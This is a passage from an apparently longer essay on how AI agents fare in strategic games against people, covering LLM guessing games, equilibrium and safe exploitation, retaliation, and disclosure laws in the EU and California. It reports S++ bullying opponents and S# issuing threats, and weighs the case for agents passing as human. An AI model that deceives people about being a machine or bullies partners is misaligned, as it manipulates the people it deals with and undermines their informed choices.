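| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classified 21 of the models as adjusting to their opponents. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0, the equilibrium, against other AIs. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment had also guessed lower against language models, but by only 6 points on average.

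A guess of about 20 against humans is a good one, because two thirds of the average those students guessed against each other is about 19. A guess of 0 against other AIs is too low for the full set of models. If all 28 had played one game together, each choosing its median guess against AIs, the average would have been about 7.8 and the target about 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed 5, would have won, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would have lost. Those 13 overestimated the other models, as some of the students had done. In a game among only the newest models in the table, 0 would have been a better choice.

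Kim calls this adjustment self-awareness, and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. There is good evidence that they consider other AIs more rational than humans, but a model could make that adjustment without any notion of itself, because much has been written about how people play the guessing game. The words "like you" are a better test of self-awareness, and they lowered the average guess by only about one point among the 21 models. Thirteen models had the same median with or without them, but 12 of those were already at 0 and could not go lower.

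The wording may also have affected the results. The printed instructions refer to "other AI models", but elsewhere Kim describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". Language models may be as sensitive to such details as the bidders in Ferraz and Houf's auctions were.

In a single round, a model has only the description to rely on, but over many rounds it can observe its opponent's behaviour. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people and language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots, each of which followed an exploitable pattern. The human data came from 411 people, and each language model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot. The leading models tracked their opponents' behaviour in more sophisticated ways than people did. A program as predictable as Timber Hill's could now face language models that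 look for such patterns in every opponent.

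## What the designers of agents can do

In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can play an equilibrium policy, so that opponents who look for patterns find none worth exploiting.

### Equilibrium play and the profit it gives up

At equilibrium, an opponent can't gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent loses only what the opponent gains, so such a change can't hurt the agent. An agent that plays its equilibrium policy therefore averages at least the value of the game against any opponent, whatever that opponent believes about machines. This holds even if the opponent has read the agent's code, as long as the agent's random draws stay secret.

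The second step fails in most other games. In the game of chicken, one equilibrium is for the car to go and the pedestrian to yield. A pedestrian who goes anyway makes a terrible mistake, but the crash is bad for the car too.

The best evidence that people can't exploit equilibrium play comes from Libratus, a poker program that approximated an equilibrium and beat four professionals who knew it was a program. However, an equilibrium policy wins little from weak opponents. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured this in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. A near-equilibrium program won 93 thousandths of a small bet per hand from a weak program called A60, while a counter-strategy designed for A60 won 2,170. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.) But counter-strategies can do poorly against opponents they weren't designed for. Six others,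 each designed for a different program, all lost to A60.

The restricted Nash response is a compromise between equilibrium play and the best response to a model of the opponent. The designer assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) adds that the opponent does the latter knowing what the agent believes. The agent plays the equilibrium of this modified game, which is ordinary equilibrium play at p = 0 and the best response to the model at p = 1.

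The rock-paper-scissors program from the first section, which plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, shows how this works:

| Confidence in the model (p) | Agent's policy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss to the most damaging opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
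| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

In the middle row, the agent gives up a third of the possible profit and cuts its worst-case loss by two thirds. Johanson and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in poker. They chose p for each opponent so that the worst-case loss was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the same units, the restricted response to A60 still won 582 against A60 and averaged 78 against all eight programs in the test, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program and −142 for the pure counter-strategy. Three of the seven restricted responses averaged slightly less than the near-equilibrium program.

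All of these opponents were programs, and building a model of each typically took five million observed hands. The Libratus match lasted 120,000 hands, so an agent would rarely get that much data on one person. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that bases its response on how confident it is in its model as it observes more hands.

Safe exploitation is a stricter standard. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2015 that this is possible when the opponent can make mistakes that lower its payoff even against equilibrium play. They call these mistakes gifts, and the agent may then risk as much as it has gained from them.

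Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equal mix averages zero whatever the opponent does. Suppose the players add a rule that anyone who shows an invalid sign loses a point. An opponent who does this once gives the agent a point, which is enough to offset the most it can expect to lose in one round of always playing paper or three rounds of the mixed policy in the table. A point won by luck doesn't count as a gift, since an opponent playing perfectly would lose such points too.

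Jeary and Turrini note that these methods have worked in small games with a known equilibrium but don't scale to games as large as no-limit poker. For two-player games that are not pure conflict, Damer and Gini propose a method in which the agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against the loss it will risk. There is still no evidence that safe exploitation works on people who know they face a machine.

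### Three players and no guarantee

Suppose any two of three players can agree to split £90, leaving the third with nothing. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a player's security level as the most it can guarantee on its own, whatever the others do. An agent's security level in this game is zero, because the other two players can always agree to take £45 each.

The game can still have an equilibrium, such as one where each pair forms a third of the time and everyone averages £30. But an equilibrium only means that no player can gain by changing their policy alone. Two players who change their policies together can each go from £30 to £45.

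Even without such a pact, the argument that an agent is safe in a two-player game fails when there is a third player. One player's mistake might cost that player £10 and the agent £20, while the third player gains £30. With only two players, the agent would have gained the £10.

An excluded agent can try to buy its way back in by offering one of the others £50 and keeping £40. But the player left out by that deal can then offer £55, and any split can be beaten by a better offer. The agent also needs someone to accept, and if people want £5 extra to side with a machine, it has to offer more than £50 to beat a person's offer of £45, which leaves it less than £40. This may be why the people labelled as AI in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment lost more through worse terms than through exclusion.

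The designer's best protection is therefore to change the agent's situation before play begins. An agent with a firm offer of £20 from someone outside the game can't end up with less than £20. A rule that every deal needs all three signatures would also prevent exclusion, though it would let any player block any deal.

### Retaliation and its price

Retaliation can deter even opponents who don't care about the agent's payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, every round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and an opponent who defects on a cooperative agent gains 2 extra points. If the agent punishes this by defecting for the next few rounds, the opponent gets 1 point instead of 3 in each. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the opponent loses an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points in the first round of punishment and 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 in the second.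 One round therefore doesn't cancel the gain from defecting, but two rounds do, since the opponent loses 3.42 points in total.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. Only S++, which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used in their experiment, was among the best on all six measures. It chooses from strategies that include five trigger strategies. Each aims for a particular compromise between the players and punishes a partner who departs from it. Five other strategies aim for the same kind of compromise but never punish.

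People reached mutual cooperation with S++ in fewer than 30% of rounds. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version that exchanges messages with its partner, including proposals and threats. In the final study, with 66 participants, mutual cooperation doubled when players could exchange messages, whether people were paired with S# or with each other. S# sent more threats and less praise than people did. It usually did what it said it would, whereas many people broke their promises.

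The participants did not know whether they were playing with a person or a program, and many could not tell, so the study can't show whether threats from a known machine work. Cooper and colleagues' bridge game provides some evidence that punishment from a known machine works, since nearly half of the people the self-driving car punished never forced it back again. But S++ punished defection and was still subject to the label effect.

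Agents can also punish honest partners by mistake. If an agent never forgives, one misread message would lead to mutual defection for the rest of the game, and each side would lose about 18 points (2 points in each of nine expected rounds). With the two-round punishment, each side loses 3.42 points. An agent could be milder still by ignoring two in five defections, chosen at random. The expected punishment would then be 0.6 × 3.42 = 2.05 points, just enough to cancel the gain from defecting.

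If both sides retaliate, each may see its own move as a response and the other's as an attack. If each answers with 20% more harm than it suffered, the harm doubles in four moves. A fixed limit on punishment, like the car's in the bridge game, prevents this escalation.

An aggressor can use the same tools. When S++ played chicken against a copy of itself, it first tried to bully the copy into accepting less. It also taught one learning algorithm to put up with being bullied. A designer who wants only deterrence has to leave such strategies out. The threat of retaliation also works only if the two sides will deal with each other again. Anthropic's shop could have refused discounts to employees it had caught lying, but a seller who meets each buyer once can't make that threat.

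### Repairs, random moves and learning

Repairs protect an agent if its owner can make them faster than opponents can find and exploit new weaknesses. Libratus's nightly repairs kept up with the professionals, but KataGo's defences against known attacks did not stop new ones.

Random moves help when an opponent profits from predicting the agent's next move, as in rock-paper-scissors or Cicero's attacks on its neighbours. They are little help when the agent misjudges its position, as KataGo did when it rated a doomed ring of stones as safe. They can also drive away partners, such as an investor who may keep the money after finding that a program repays only 70% of the time.

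An agent that learns from its opponents can be easier to exploit than one with a fixed policy. Suppose an agent counts an opponent's past throws in rock-paper-scissors and always plays the best response to them. An opponent who keeps the same count can predict its next throw. If she has mostly thrown rock, the agent will play paper, so she throws scissors. She can win every game in which the count gives a single best response, whereas the fixed program that favours rock loses far less.

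Something similar can happen in a shop. Suppose an agent lowers its price to a regular customer by £1 whenever the customer refuses to buy. If going without the product for a day costs the customer £3, refusing pays off if they make more than three later purchases. The agent's estimate of what the customer will pay would then be too low, because the customer is refusing in order to get a lower price.

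*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that agents which exploit opponents need protection against deceptive opponents and errors in their own models. A restricted Nash response offers some protection by limiting how much the agent can lose by trusting its model. Pooling data from many opponents also helps because it reduces each one's influence, though a group acting together can still steer the agent. Most of the evidence on steering comes from contests between programs, and it is unclear how often people try to steer a machine when they know it is learning from them.

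### The case for hiding and the right to know

An agent that passes as human avoids the label effect. People cooperated more with S++ when they thought it was human, and participants in Dvorak and colleagues' bargaining games treated a partner like a person when they didn't know whether it was a human or a machine. People who don't know they are facing a machine may also gain when the alternative is mutual defection.

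Whether that person benefits depends on why she would have treated a machine differently. If she wrongly expects a machine not to return cooperation, hiding its identity prevents a mistake that would leave her worse off. But she may just not want to give money to a machine. In Karpus and colleagues' Trust game, a second player who would keep 100 points when playing an AI but settle for 70 when playing a person loses 30 points if the AI passes as human. The deception makes her generous when she would not have chosen to be. Only the first case gives the designer a defence that the deceived person might accept, and an experiment that measures only cooperation can't distinguish the two cases.

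Concealment may also erode the trust and fear of retaliation that everyone relies on, and that protect hidden agents such as the bots in Diplomacy, as more agents hide. The experiments have not found this yet, but they were too short to show the effects of years of dealing with hidden agents. Concealment is also risky in practice because websites can often recognise agents, and an agent caught posing as a person gives others a good reason to distrust it.

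### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, designers now have little choice about whether to disclose that an agent is a machine. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers (those who develop an AI system or market it under their own name) to design any system that deals directly with people so that they know it is AI. The only exceptions are some law-enforcement systems and cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, left this duty in place. A grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European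 Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The Act does not use the word "agent", as the legal publisher Conventus Law points out, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to agents that negotiate, conclude contracts or make purchases if they can interact with people along the way. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, the agent must identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. It must also do so when anyone asks what it is. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

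Two kinds of negotiation fall outside the duty. One is an exchange purely between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. A program that only sends orders to a stock exchange's computers would probably be exempt, so traders like Larsen and Veiby would still have to work out that they were trading against a machine. The other is a negotiation in which a person properly reviews the AI's messages and sends them. A salesperson who does this can use an AI's words and tactics without telling the customer.

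The Commission's reasons for the duty include preventing deception and helping people avoid relying too much on AI. In the bargaining and cooperation experiments, the more common problem was that people treated the machine worse. The requirement to name the person behind an agent could reduce this problem, since people care more about a machine whose earnings go to someone, but the bargaining experiments suggest it won't eliminate it.

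### California's bot laws

California's rule is much narrower. Since July 2019, *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has banned using a bot to mislead someone in California online about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clearly and conspicuously disclosing the bot removes liability. The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person" (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). Individuals can't sue under it, but the state's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019).

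An agent that haggles honestly without saying that it is a machine probably doesn't break this law, because it doesn't deceive anyone about the content of its offers. The same agent would have to tell a person in the EU that it is a machine.

The governor approved a second law, *AB 1609* (2026), on 28 September. It forbids large businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. From 1 January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). Customers can also ask for a human during business hours, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the company must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day.

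This gives customers a way out that few participants in the experiments had, but only customers get it. The law defines a customer as a natural person living in California, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes, so it doesn't require a shopper's own agent to reveal itself to the company. A broader bill would have required bots to identify themselves before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) shows that the bill has been stuck in committee since August 2025.

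### What else a disclosure can say

Designers who must disclose that an agent is a machine still have some choice in how they word it. The European Commission's guidelines rule out vague labels such as "assistant", but they don't stop an agent from adding true information about how it behaves. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, general encouragement to treat the bot like a person had little effect. Describing the agent's specific policy may work better, as the tit-for-tat experiment in March's review suggests.
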